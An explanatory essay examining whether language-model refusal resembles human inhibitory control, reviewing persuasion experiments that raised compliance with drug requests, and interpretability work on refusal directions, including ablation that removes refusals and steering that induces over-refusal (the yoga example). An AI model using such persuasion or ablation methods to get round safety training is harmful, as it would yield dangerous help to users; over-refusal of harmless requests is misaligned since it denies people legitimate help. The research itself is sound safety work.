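# Is trained refusal in language models a form of inhibitory control that salient context can override?

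## What would make a refusal an act of inhibition?

Large language models are programs that produce text. Most people use chat models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which reply to a user's messages. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help making weapons or illegal drugs. A trained refusal is one that results from this training, whatever happens inside the model when it declines. These refusals sometimes fail when the same request appears with different text around it.

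Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports a persuasion experiment in which Lennart Meincke of Wharton's Generative AI Labs and several co-authors held 126,000 conversations with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one test, they asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 how to make a controlled drug. The model complied 6% of the time when the text attributed the request to a stranger, and 66% of the time when it attributed the same request to someone with a close personal tie. That result was extreme. Across the whole experiment, persuasion tactics raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, a markedly weaker effect than the team had found in older models.

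The harm the drug could do does not depend on who asks for the instructions. Similarly, a person who has given up sweets may take one from an open box on the table, even though their reasons for abstaining are as good as they were that morning. Those reasons are less immediate than the sweets in front of them. Psychologists explain such lapses as failures of inhibitory control. Whether that explanation literally applies to the model's lapse depends on what inhibitory control is and what a model does when it refuses.

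### Two tasks that call for holding back

Inhibitory control is the ability to withhold or override a response that would otherwise occur. Diamond (2013), in *Executive Functions*, describes it as controlling attention, behaviour, thoughts or emotions so as to "override a strong internal predisposition or external lure" and do what is needed instead. The overridden response is called the prepotent response, the one that a situation triggers most strongly by habit or default. Without a prepotent response there is nothing to inhibit, so someone who dislikes sweets needs no self-control to leave them alone.

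The go/no-go task creates a prepotent response. *A Hierarchical Model of Inhibitory Control* describes a version in which letters appear on a screen one at a time, for three quarters of a second each. Participants press a key as fast as they can for Y or Z and do nothing for X. Three quarters of the trials require a press, and X never appears more than twice in a row, so pressing soon becomes a habit. Pressing the key for X counts as a failure to inhibit.

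*Validation of a battery of inhibitory control tasks reveals a multifaceted structure* tested 20 non-human primates on a touchscreen go/no-go task. The animals responded correctly on 99.8% of go trials but held back on only 47.3% of no-go trials, which shows how strong the pull to touch the screen was. They were also slower to touch it on no-go trials, which the paper interprets as a sign that they were trying to override the habit.

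In the Stroop task, the prepotent response is reading, a habit participants bring from everyday life. They see the word "green" printed in red ink and have to name the ink colour. Literate adults have practised reading words far more than naming ink colours, so they are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. *The Stroop Effect* describes a later experiment that varied the printed words. Interference was greatest for the names of other ink colours in the set, and about half as large for colours outside it. It was smaller still for words merely associated with colour, such as "lemon", then for common words and rare words, and smallest, though still present, for unpronounceable strings of letters. The amount of interference therefore depends on how closely the irrelevant word relates to the answer.

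Refusal looks more like the Stroop task than like go/no-go. A model that refuses writes a different response rather than none, much as the Stroop participant says "red" instead of "green". Diamond regards go/no-go as an unusual case of inhibitory control, because most situations outside the laboratory require people to hold back one response to make another.

The Stroop task is also the one where the role of inhibition is in doubt. Stroop noted in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935) that writers used "interference" and "inhibition" almost indiscriminately, and Diamond notes that not everyone agrees the task requires inhibitory control. The response to the ink colour might slowly outcompete the response to the word, without any process suppressing the word.

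With practice, stopping may become automatic. *Should I Stop or Should I Go?* reviews experiments in which people learned to respond to one category of words, such as words for living things, and to withhold the response for another. After the experimenters reversed the rule, people responded more slowly to the old stop words than to new words, as though the old words themselves had come to trigger stopping. *What Is Trained During Food Go/No-Go Training?* applies the same idea to training people to resist certain foods. People need deliberate control at first, but not once the sight of the food is enough to stop the hand. The paper calls the end state a "learned reflex". A refusal trained into a model over many examples could be a reflex of this kind. It would still be stopping, but it would not involve anything like a person weighing a temptation against a rule.

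### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The same process produces both refusals and helpful answers. At first, a refusal and a helpful answer may differ only in which token the software happened to pick.

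A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token, or piece of text, as a list of numbers called an activation, which the next layer alters. One of the small Meta models examined in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) has 16 layers, with 2,048 numbers in each activation. Within the layers, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens and gives some more influence than others. A developer's safety instruction at the top of a conversation and a user's plea in the latest message both affect the next token through attention, which is also divided among everything else in the text. What the model learned in training is stored separately in its weights, the fixed numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input.

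A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of human writing. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular habit of answering questions. Some refusal is already present at this stage, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the mechanism behind it is much weaker than in models trained further.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. *SPIRIT* (2025) gives the usual order. The model first learns to imitate examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from comparisons between better and worse replies (preference optimisation). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the comparisons to train a second model to score replies, then use those scores to train the first. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the scoring model and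 trains the chat model directly on the comparisons.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) write in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that this later training makes models "obey benign requests but refuse harmful ones". (They also found a direction in the activations that raises or lowers the chance of refusal.) The parallel with go/no-go is fairly close. If most requests in training and in use are harmless, complying is the practised response, like pressing the key for a participant who sees mostly Ys and Zs, and refusing is the exception. On this view, the prepotent response in a chat model is helpfulness, which the developers also trained in, rather than a tendency left over from pretraining.

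Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue on theoretical grounds, without measurements, that human feedback mostly changes the relative prominence of patterns a model learned from human writing and does not remove the coercive or harmful ones. Even if they are right, this shows only that a harmful answer remains available. For a refusal to be an act of inhibition, the model must also have been on the point of giving that answer.

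### The hypothesis, and who has proposed it

The hypothesis can now be put exactly. Trained refusal is a form of inhibitory control if three things hold when a model declines a harmful request:

- The model has, at that moment, a stronger tendency to comply, which would produce an answer if nothing intervened.
- Some process that responds to the harmfulness of the request withholds that answer.
- Refusal fails under contextual pressure because the pressure strengthens the tendency or weakens the process, and not because the model has stopped registering the request as harmful.

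Refusal may just be the most likely continuation of a certain kind of text, so that when the text changes, a different continuation becomes more likely. This explanation is simpler than inhibition, and the Wharton result fits both equally well. The result also fits a third explanation, that the altered context made the request look less harmful. A failed refusal is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model was inhibiting an answer.

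Several authors have compared refusal with self-control, though mostly in passing. Hildebrandt and colleagues open their paper with human impulse control and its basis in the prefrontal cortex. They then compare activations for harmful and harmless requests in six small models and find that the two sets separate clearly. This result concerns how the models tell requests apart, and none of the experiments test for impulse control.

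In *Automatic Minds*, Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) compare language models with people under hypnosis. They argue that in both, an immediate cue, such as a therapist's suggestion or a user's prompt, can override stable knowledge. They draw on the psychologists Norman and Shallice's model of human action, in which an automatic process selects among competing routine actions and a supervisory system steps in when routine is not good enough. They argue that hypnosis impairs this supervisory system and that language models never had one. They call the parallels "functional, not literal".

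But this comparison counts against the inhibition hypothesis. If a model has no supervisor, then nothing in it can hold back a routine response, and refusal is just another routine response that prevails over the others only some of the time. Riva and colleagues also hold that models have no mechanism for deliberation and that their step-by-step explanations are only pattern matching. These claims are harder to defend for current reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer and get better results by doing so.

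Sornette and colleagues also use the prefrontal cortex as an illustration. It can suppress impulses, they write, but stress, fear and time pressure routinely defeat it, and safety training is fragile in a similar way. They do not claim that language models behave like humans, and they consider it a mistake to treat harmful outputs as a pathology. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, calls failed refusal a "behavioural-control pathology". It reports measurements in which successful refusals go with more activity in a part of the model's activations labelled "Legal-Moral Evaluation", and failed ones with more in a part labelled "Concrete Action Processing". But a model that is writing out instructions ought to show more activity related to concrete action whatever led it to start, so the finding does not show whether control failed or the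 tendency to comply was simply stronger than the tendency to refuse.

Researchers can also give models the psychologists' tasks directly. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) used the flanker task, in which participants respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters on either side. The open-weight models they tested were nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same response. When the outer letters called for the opposite response, accuracy fell to around 40–60%, compared with 93–96% for people. This may reflect weak inhibition or equally, as de Langis and colleagues point out, trouble with the idea of a centre. They also left out reasoning models and did not let the others reason in writing, so the result is little evidence about models that do. The task is also quite different from refusal, since it requires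 ignoring irrelevant letters rather than declining to help with something like a crime.

### What inhibition would predict

If analogies cannot settle the matter, predictions might. An inhibitory account of refusal leads to four:

1. A model that refuses has a stronger response in reserve. Remove whatever produces the refusal, and a competent answer should come out, not silence or nonsense.
2. Salient cues, meaning information that is immediate and easily noticed, should matter most when attention is narrow (a condition psychologists call myopia), and they should work in both directions. A prominent reason to comply should weaken refusal, and an equally prominent reminder of the harm should strengthen it.
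3. Stopping should get harder once the act has begun, as it does for people in the stop-signal task. A model that has already written the start of a harmful answer should break off less often than it would have refused at the outset.
4. Deliberation should help. A model that reasons in writing before it replies should refuse harmful requests more reliably than one that replies at once.

Some of these predictions are better tests of inhibition than others. Cues, head starts and extra thought could all change which of two responses wins, even if no process suppressed either of them. The first prediction comes closest to testing for suppression, but an answer that appears once the refusal is gone might only have been the next most likely response.

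The human evidence behind the prediction about deliberation suggests that waiting can help because an impulse fades, even when children can't use the time to think. Diamond reports that young children make fewer impulsive errors when someone helps them wait. To test whether thinking explains this, Diamond and colleagues kept preschoolers too busy with a guessing game to work anything out during the delay, and the children still avoided opening boxes they were supposed to leave shut. Nothing in a language model fades between tokens, because nothing runs in between. If reasoning first makes a model refuse more reliably, the benefit has to come from what the model writes or from the extra computation, not from the passage of time.

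A separate claim often accompanies these four, that self-control wears out with use. Diamond's 2013 review presents it as a consistent finding that people who have just exerted self-control do worse on a second task that needs it. Psychologists call this ego depletion, but later attempts to replicate it failed. Inhibition does not depend on this effect, because a process can hold back a response on a single occasion whether or not it draws on a supply that can run low. Research on learned stopping even suggests that repeatedly withholding a response to the same thing makes withholding it easier. So a model that refused the hundredth harmful request as firmly as the first could still be inhibiting a response each time. If its refusals did weaken over a long conversation, fatigue would be only one possible explanation, since the model would also have much more text in its context.

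## What happens inside a model when it refuses?

Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations while it refuses, change those activations, and see what it does next. Psychologists have no comparable access to the brain of a person resisting a sweet. If refusal involves holding back an answer, these experiments are a good way to detect it.

### Measuring a refusal direction

Each activation is a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. A direction is an arrow in that space. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions, so that the further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

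To find an arrow for refusal, Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They recorded activations at the tokens that chat software inserts between the user's instruction and the model's reply. Then they averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other:

r = h − s

Here h is the mean activation on the harmful instructions, s is the mean on the harmless ones, and r is the refusal direction. Each combination of layer and token position gives a slightly different direction. The team tested them all on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

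Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (4, 5) and (6, 3), with a mean of (5, 4). Two harmless requests produce (1, 1) and (3, −1), with a mean of (2, 0). The refusal direction is then (5, 4) − (2, 0) = (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing it by its length gives an arrow of length 1, u = (0.6, 0.8). We find how far an activation lies along this arrow by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in u and adding the results. The harmful request at (6, 3) scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. The harmless one at (3, −1) scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.

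Researchers can then intervene in two ways. Steering adds the arrow to an activation x, giving x + r. In the example, this moves the harmless request from (3, −1) to (6, 3), exactly where one of the harmful requests was. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the arrow:

x − (x · u)u

The dot means the multiplying and adding just described. Ablation moves the harmful request from (6, 3) to (6, 3) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8), which scores zero. It moves the harmless request at (3, −1) to the same point, so the two become indistinguishable. But a real activation has thousands of numbers, and removing one direction leaves nearly everything else about the request in place.

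The subtraction always produces an arrow, but it doesn't establish what the arrow represents, because harmful and harmless requests differ in topic and wording as well as in whether the model refuses them. The formula is still standard, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it unchanged. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, which ties the arrow more closely to the model's behaviour.

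A direction meant to capture refusal can also reflect the topic of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied how a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, declines questions it can't answer. The direction computed as a difference of means picked up the subject of the questions and how recent their content was. The direction from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, mostly reflected the words that open a refusal. These results concern missing knowledge, and the paper did not test whether refusing harmful requests uses the same direction.

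### Adding and removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested their directions on 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the team removed the direction at every layer and every token, the models refused far less often and wrote unsafe answers instead. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. One model, asked to list the physical benefits of yoga, refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

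Ablation did little other damage. With the direction removed, the largest Llama 3 model's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on arithmetic problems. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

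Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it largely stops refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. These experiments don't show what normally activates the direction.

The paper's own results also limit the claim that this direction is necessary for refusal. The Llama 2 models come with a default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that contains safety guidelines. With the direction removed, the smallest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a set of harmful requests without that prompt and 22.6% with it. For the largest Llama 2 model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. So something other than this direction could still keep those models from complying. The Qwen models showed no such gap, and further analysis suggested that the wording of the Llama 2 prompt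 did not fully explain the difference.

Models may also have backup features for refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break an activation down into a small number of active features. They searched two models for features whose removal turned refusals into harmful answers. Many of the features they found, 77 of 110 in a Llama model, were inactive on the harmful prompts. Removing all 110 succeeded on 70% of 861 prompts, but removing only the active ones succeeded on about 43%. Prakash and colleagues infer that the inactive features switch on and serve the same function when others are removed. So if a model still refuses after one component is removed, that doesn't show that the component played no part in refusal beforehand.

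Adding the full vector at every token may put a model into a state that no ordinary request would produce, which weakens the claim that the direction is sufficient for refusal. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what the direction means, and that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. The yoga reply fits either reading, since the model may have come to treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have been pushed into refusing and then supplied the reason that usually comes with a refusal.

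### Judging harm and declining to help

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these readings. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the fixed text that chat software adds before the reply. They had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without this fixed text, which suggested that the refusal might form there.

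The informative cases were the harmful requests the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, and activations for refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless ones. Just before the reply, activations instead grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, regardless of whether the request was harmful. The activations seemed to reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and the model's upcoming response at the later one.

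Taking the difference of means at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that this direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction, on a scale where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Steering along either direction still made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two had different functions.

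The team therefore changed the question. After a request, such as one about making a cake, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the model must now give the agreeable-sounding answer when it detects harm. Without steering, the model answered "No" for the cake. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

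The first of these results is strong evidence, because the harmfulness direction should not have produced "Certainly" if it merely made the model more inclined to refuse. The second is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer about a cake and a word that can begin a refusal. The refusal direction may have left the model's judgment of harm unchanged, or it may have pushed the model towards negative words. Zhao and colleagues also added the refusal direction with a harmful request, where the right answer was "Certainly", and the model answered "No". If the direction had raised the model's estimate of harm, the answer would have stayed "Certainly", so the direction can't just be a measure of perceived danger.

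The inhibition hypothesis requires that when refusal fails, the model has still detected the harm. For some kinds of attack, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal dropped while the harmfulness signal stayed high. They also built a detector that reads harmfulness from the model's activations. It caught 75% of the harmful requests that one Qwen model had been persuaded to accept, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. In most of these cases, then, the activations still encoded the request's harmfulness when the model complied. In the remaining quarter, they looked more like those for harmless requests, which fits the rival explanation that persuasion made the request seem less harmful.

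The harmfulness direction also warrants caution. It comes from a single token, which may differ between harmful and harmless requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In the data that *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used to compute its directions, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word rather than punctuation, against 19% of the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of the last token explained how far requests lay along the harmfulness direction. Some signal did seem to survive the paper's correction for this. A difference in punctuation could also hardly explain why steering made a model call a cake harmful, so the causal test by Zhao and colleagues is stronger evidence than the clustering that led to it.

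Some of the ability to recognise harm seems to come before refusal training. An exploratory study, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, extracted directions from 39 saved stages of one model's training, that of Olmo 3 7B. Directions from late in pretraining could already steer the finished chat model a little, and those from any later stage steered it much more effectively. This is consistent with the idea that a model first learns from human writing what counts as harmful, and developers then train it to act on that. The link between the two appears loose enough to be worth strengthening, and *HARC* (2026) presents a training method that aims to do so by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions.

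### One direction or many?

The difference-of-means formula can only produce one arrow. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started with a random arrow and adjusted it, much as training adjusts a network's weights, until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them without changing answers to harmless requests. The arrows they found this way did about 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores than difference-of-means arrows, so some of the earlier side effects came from other things mixed into the average.

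The team then looked for groups of such arrows and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A cone here is the set of all arrows made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. In two dimensions, if one basic arrow points up and another points right, the cone contains every arrow between them. Each arrow in a refusal cone controls refusal to some extent, but a larger share of them worked poorly in cones with more dimensions.

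Directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of a perpendicular pair weakened the other in later layers, because each layer mixes its inputs before passing them on. They therefore searched for directions that stayed equally strong when they ablated the others, and found several. Each could disable some refusals. In one small Gemma model, removing four or more of them together disabled refusals more effectively than removing the original direction. Adding text to a request could also weaken one of them, so they are not just products of editing activations by hand. However, the team optimised all of them towards the same example replies, which may have hidden mechanisms that differ more.

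Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, answer incomplete questions, do things the model can't do, and talk as though it had a body. Most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly distinct. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. In Gemma, every direction brought the refusal rate to at least 92% for harmful requests and 93% for harmless ones. Those figures come from strong steering, and directions have little room to differ when a model refuses almost everything. However, the paper reports that the two rates also rose together under weaker steering.

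The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. Some led it to stress that it was not human, others to say that it was confused, and others to cite the law or give a moral judgment. The paper found that all 11 kinds shared a small core of features in the activations, but many more features belonged to only one or a few kinds.

Preventing refusals by removing a direction was much harder than causing them by adding one. On a mixed set of harmful prompts that the Gemma model normally refused, ablating a direction from any one category eliminated at most 14.1% of refusals, while ablating a direction computed from all 11 categories together eliminated 81.1%. Adding almost any roughly correct direction can cause a refusal, but preventing refusals requires finding what the different kinds have in common. This is another reason to interpret "sufficient" cautiously. If 11 different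 directions are each nearly sufficient, passing that test does not show which one the model normally relies on.

Knowledge and safety refusals share much of this common part. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In each set, one question was unanswerable (for example, it concerned a person who doesn't exist), and another was inappropriate because it concerned a real and sensitive target. The other two were near-copies of these that a model should answer. The wording barely changed, so differences in topic could not explain much of the result.

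The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. A probe trained on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Features specific to each kind became prominent mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues describe this as committing first and specifying later, meaning that the refusal is determined before the grounds the model will give for it. Their steering results varied more between models than these measurements did. Steering increased refusal by a large amount in the Llama model they had trained and by less in Gemma.

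If this is right, the reason a model gives for refusing is a poor guide to why it refused. That would help explain the yoga reply, where steering pushed the model into a refusal and the later layers then produced a reason for it.

### Where refusal sits in the network

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a second main part, called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the activation at each token separately. Most of a model's weights are in the MLPs.

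*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) investigates which part of a model holds the effects of safety training by testing hybrids of a safety-trained model and its counterpart without that training. The tests used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. A hybrid with the safety-trained MLPs refused 61 of them, while one with the safety-trained attention refused only 8. Since the complete safety-trained model refused all 100, many of the remaining refusals must depend on the parts working together.

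Within the MLPs, layers 8 to 11 contributed most. On their own they restored 13 refusals out of 100, more than any other block of four layers, and they came first in all six searches across two pairs of models. In the second pair, however, no single block had much effect on its own. The effects of the blocks were also not additive. In the first model, six of the seven blocks together produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced that to 61.

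The hybrid with safety-trained MLPs also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, a mistake called over-refusal, while the attention hybrid refused 2. The prompts were chosen to provoke this mistake, so a normal user would see it far less often. The result suggests that, in this model, over-refusal and correct refusal rely largely on the same weights.

Attention may still matter for refusal, because the hybrids show only what safety training changed, not what both models already shared. Arditi and colleagues found attention heads, the separate units within attention, that write to the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. Attention may carry information about the harmful request to the point where the reply begins, and the MLPs may then turn it into a refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes this division of labour in its title. Zong and colleagues say they located where the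 relevant information is stored, not how the model computes with it. Their models were also small by current standards, at 7 to 8 billion weights.

### A brake, a switch or a choice of reply?

The refusal direction might act as a brake, holding back an answer that is already forming. It might instead act as a switch that puts the model into one of two states, refusing or complying. A third possibility is that a refusal is one of several replies the model could give, and the direction changes how likely each one is.

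Refusal works more like a dial than a simple switch, since stronger steering produces refusals more often. Models can also deflect, replying without either giving the information or openly declining. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how a Gemma model responds to questions about itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. Normally it formally refused 65% of them and deflected the other 35%. After features associated with these refusals were ablated, it refused 40%, deflected 50% and did something else with the remaining 10%.

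The measured drop in refusals depended on the method. With a classifier that looked for typical refusal phrasing, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 35%. A second model, which rated how far each reply complied, found little change. The intervention had mostly changed the wording of the replies, which still provided very little of what was requested. Studies that count refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" can therefore overstate the effect of ablation. Arditi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also using a classifier to check whether the replies were harmful.

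In a further test, Khindkar and Povarova changed the style of a model's refusals while leaving the decision to refuse largely alone. They added a direction for harmful content while the model answered questions about itself. It still refused more than 80% of the time, but words about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. The samples were small, with only 10 prompts in this test, but the results fit the idea that the model selects among replies better than the idea that a single mechanism blocks them.

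Some evidence looks like suppression, meaning a process that acts directly on a response to weaken it. Son and colleagues found that their common refusal direction raised the scores of words like "sorry" and lowered those of "yes", "sure" and "certainly". But a model's probabilities for the next word depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose that "sure" has a score of 3 and "sorry" a score of 1, and that these are the only candidates. Lowering "sure" by 2 and raising "sorry" by 2 gives the same probabilities as leaving "sure" alone and raising "sorry" by 4. The first description sounds like suppression and the second like competition, in which one response wins because it has more support, but both describe the same effect on the next word.

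With a full vocabulary, the finding shows that "sure" weakens relative to unrelated words as well as to "sorry". But "sure" is only an opening word, and the finding doesn't establish whether the direction also weakens the harmful answer that might have followed.

Inducing refusal by adding a direction, and preventing it by removing that direction, can't show that a refusing model was struggling to hold back an answer. Arditi and colleagues note that researchers have also found directions for humour, sentiment, topic and language, and have used them to steer what models write. If adding a direction makes a model write in French, and removing it brings back English, nobody would conclude that the model had been struggling to hold back English.

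The separation between judging harm and refusing is more encouraging for the inhibition hypothesis, since any process that withholds harmful answers needs some way to detect harm. But a spam filter also scores a message and then files it, without suppressing any tendency to deliver it. To tell whether refusal is inhibition or just a choice of reply, researchers have to find out whether the answer the model didn't give was the stronger response before the model refused.

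## Is refusal holding back a stronger response?

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether people override a habit by suppressing it or by strengthening a competing response. Much of that debate also applies to refusal in language models.

### The dispute over inhibition in people

In *The Concept of Inhibition in Cognition*, MacLeod (2007) defines cognitive inhibition as stopping or overriding a mental process, in whole or in part, whether or not the person intends it. Inhibition usually makes the process slower or less likely than in a neutral condition. MacLeod accepts that people can cancel actions and that neurons inhibit one another, but doubts that we can infer much about thoughts from either fact. Inhibitory neurons also help to activate thoughts, so their existence doesn't show that the mind suppresses thoughts.

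MacLeod also distinguishes interference, a measured drop in performance, from inhibition, one possible explanation for that drop. Researchers who use the words interchangeably risk arguing in a circle, inferring inhibition from slow responses and then using it to explain them. Even the size of the drop depends on the neutral condition researchers choose for comparison.

*In Opposition to Inhibition* (MacLeod, Dodd and colleagues, 2003) applies this criticism to several well-known effects, including negative priming. Suppose someone naming ink colors sees the word "red" in blue ink and answers "blue". If the next item is "green" in red ink, they take longer to answer "red" than they would after an unrelated item. The usual explanation is that they suppressed "red" the first time and must now undo that suppression. MacLeod and colleagues instead explain such effects by memory retrieval and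 conflict between possible responses. For example, seeing red ink might remind the person that they just ignored the word "red", which could slow the answer without any suppression.

Researchers also dispute whether inhibition is a single ability. If it were, people who did well on one test of it should tend to do well on others. Friedman and Miyake (2004) found that overriding a prepotent response and ignoring distractions were closely related, but that resisting interference from earlier memories was separate. They concluded that "the term inhibition has been overextended". *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* reviews later work in which a general ability to keep a goal in mind fully accounted for the differences between people, leaving no distinct inhibition ability. On this view, the hard part is remembering what one is trying to do, and stopping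 may be fairly automatic.

Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018) found that individual inhibition tasks gave reliable scores but correlated only weakly with one another. Defenders of the view that inhibition is a single ability attributed this to noisy measurements and to some people favouring speed while others favour accuracy. Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025) tested both explanations in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty*. They reanalysed six datasets with a statistical model that estimates how fast a person takes in evidence separately from how cautious they are. The measures still did not correlate.

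Some researchers still defend attention control as a measurable ability. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) reports measures of it that are both reliable and correlated. However, the paper excludes by design the traditional tasks that compare response times with and without conflict, and it notes that the Stroop effect may be specific to the Stroop task.

Everyone might use suppression in all of these tasks despite the weak correlations, since skill at one might tell us little about skill at another. Apšvalka, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic targeting enables domain-general inhibitory control over action and thought*, argue, against MacLeod, that the prefrontal cortex inhibits both actions and thoughts. *Dynamic Neural Deactivation Bridges Direct and Competitive Inhibition Processes* (2025) distinguishes directly blocking something, such as an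 intrusive thought, from prioritising one thing over its rivals, such as a conversation in a noisy room. Damage to prefrontal regions can impair direct blocking while largely sparing prioritising. So people may well do both, and the dispute is about which one a given task requires.

### How a weaker response can win

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, showed that a network could reproduce the Stroop effect without its goal suppressing anything. The network has two pathways, one for the ink colour and one for the word, which meet at the units that represent the possible answers. The word pathway has stronger connections because the network has had more practice at reading. Two further units represent the goal, which is set by the instruction "name the colour" or "read the word".

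Each unit in a pathway converts its total input, x, into an activation between 0 and 1:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

This curve is steep when x is near 0 and almost flat when x is far below it. Without an instruction, the units in both pathways rest at around −4. If a colour or word adds 2, the input rises from −4 to −2, but the activation rises only from 0.02 to 0.12. The instruction to name the colour adds 4 to the units in the colour pathway, so they rest at 0. The same signal then raises their activation from 0.50 to 0.88.

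The instruction makes the colour pathway more responsive without weakening the word pathway, so the colour can determine the response despite its weaker connections. The word still partly activates its own answer, so a conflicting word slows the response.

Cohen and colleagues chose this version because it was simple, and suspected that attention in people both strengthens the relevant pathway and weakens the irrelevant one. So their simulation shows that a goal can overcome a habit without suppressing it, but not that people do it this way.

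Refusal could work like this too. Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a harmful request, and refusing has a score of 6 while complying has a score of 3. To get probabilities, we raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide by the total:

P(refuse) = e^6 / (e^6 + e^3) ≈ 403 / (403 + 20) ≈ 0.95

Now add a salient cue, such as a remark that the request comes from a close friend. If the cue adds 4 to the score for complying, that score becomes 7:

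P(refuse) = e^6 / (e^6 + e^7) ≈ 403 / (403 + 1,097) ≈ 0.27

The model now complies nearly three times out of four. Context has overridden the refusal, but the model suppressed no other response before or after the cue.

An inhibitory process could produce the same figures. Suppose the request gives complying a score of 8, and a harm-detecting process subtracts 5, leaving 3. The cue weakens this process, so it subtracts only 1, leaving 7. Refusing scores 6 throughout. The probability of refusal again falls from 0.95 to 0.27, but in this model the process was holding back a stronger response, since complying would otherwise have scored 8 against 6 for refusing. Counting refusals therefore can't distinguish the two models.

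Counting other kinds of reply would help a little. Suppose the model can also deflect, and that deflecting has a score of 2. If the cue adds 4 to the score for complying, a refusal remains about 55 times as likely as a deflection. If the cue instead subtracts 4 from the score for refusing, refusals and deflections become equally likely. The ratio of refusals to deflections could therefore show whether a cue had strengthened compliance or weakened refusal, but not whether compliance grew stronger because it gained support or because something stopped suppressing it.

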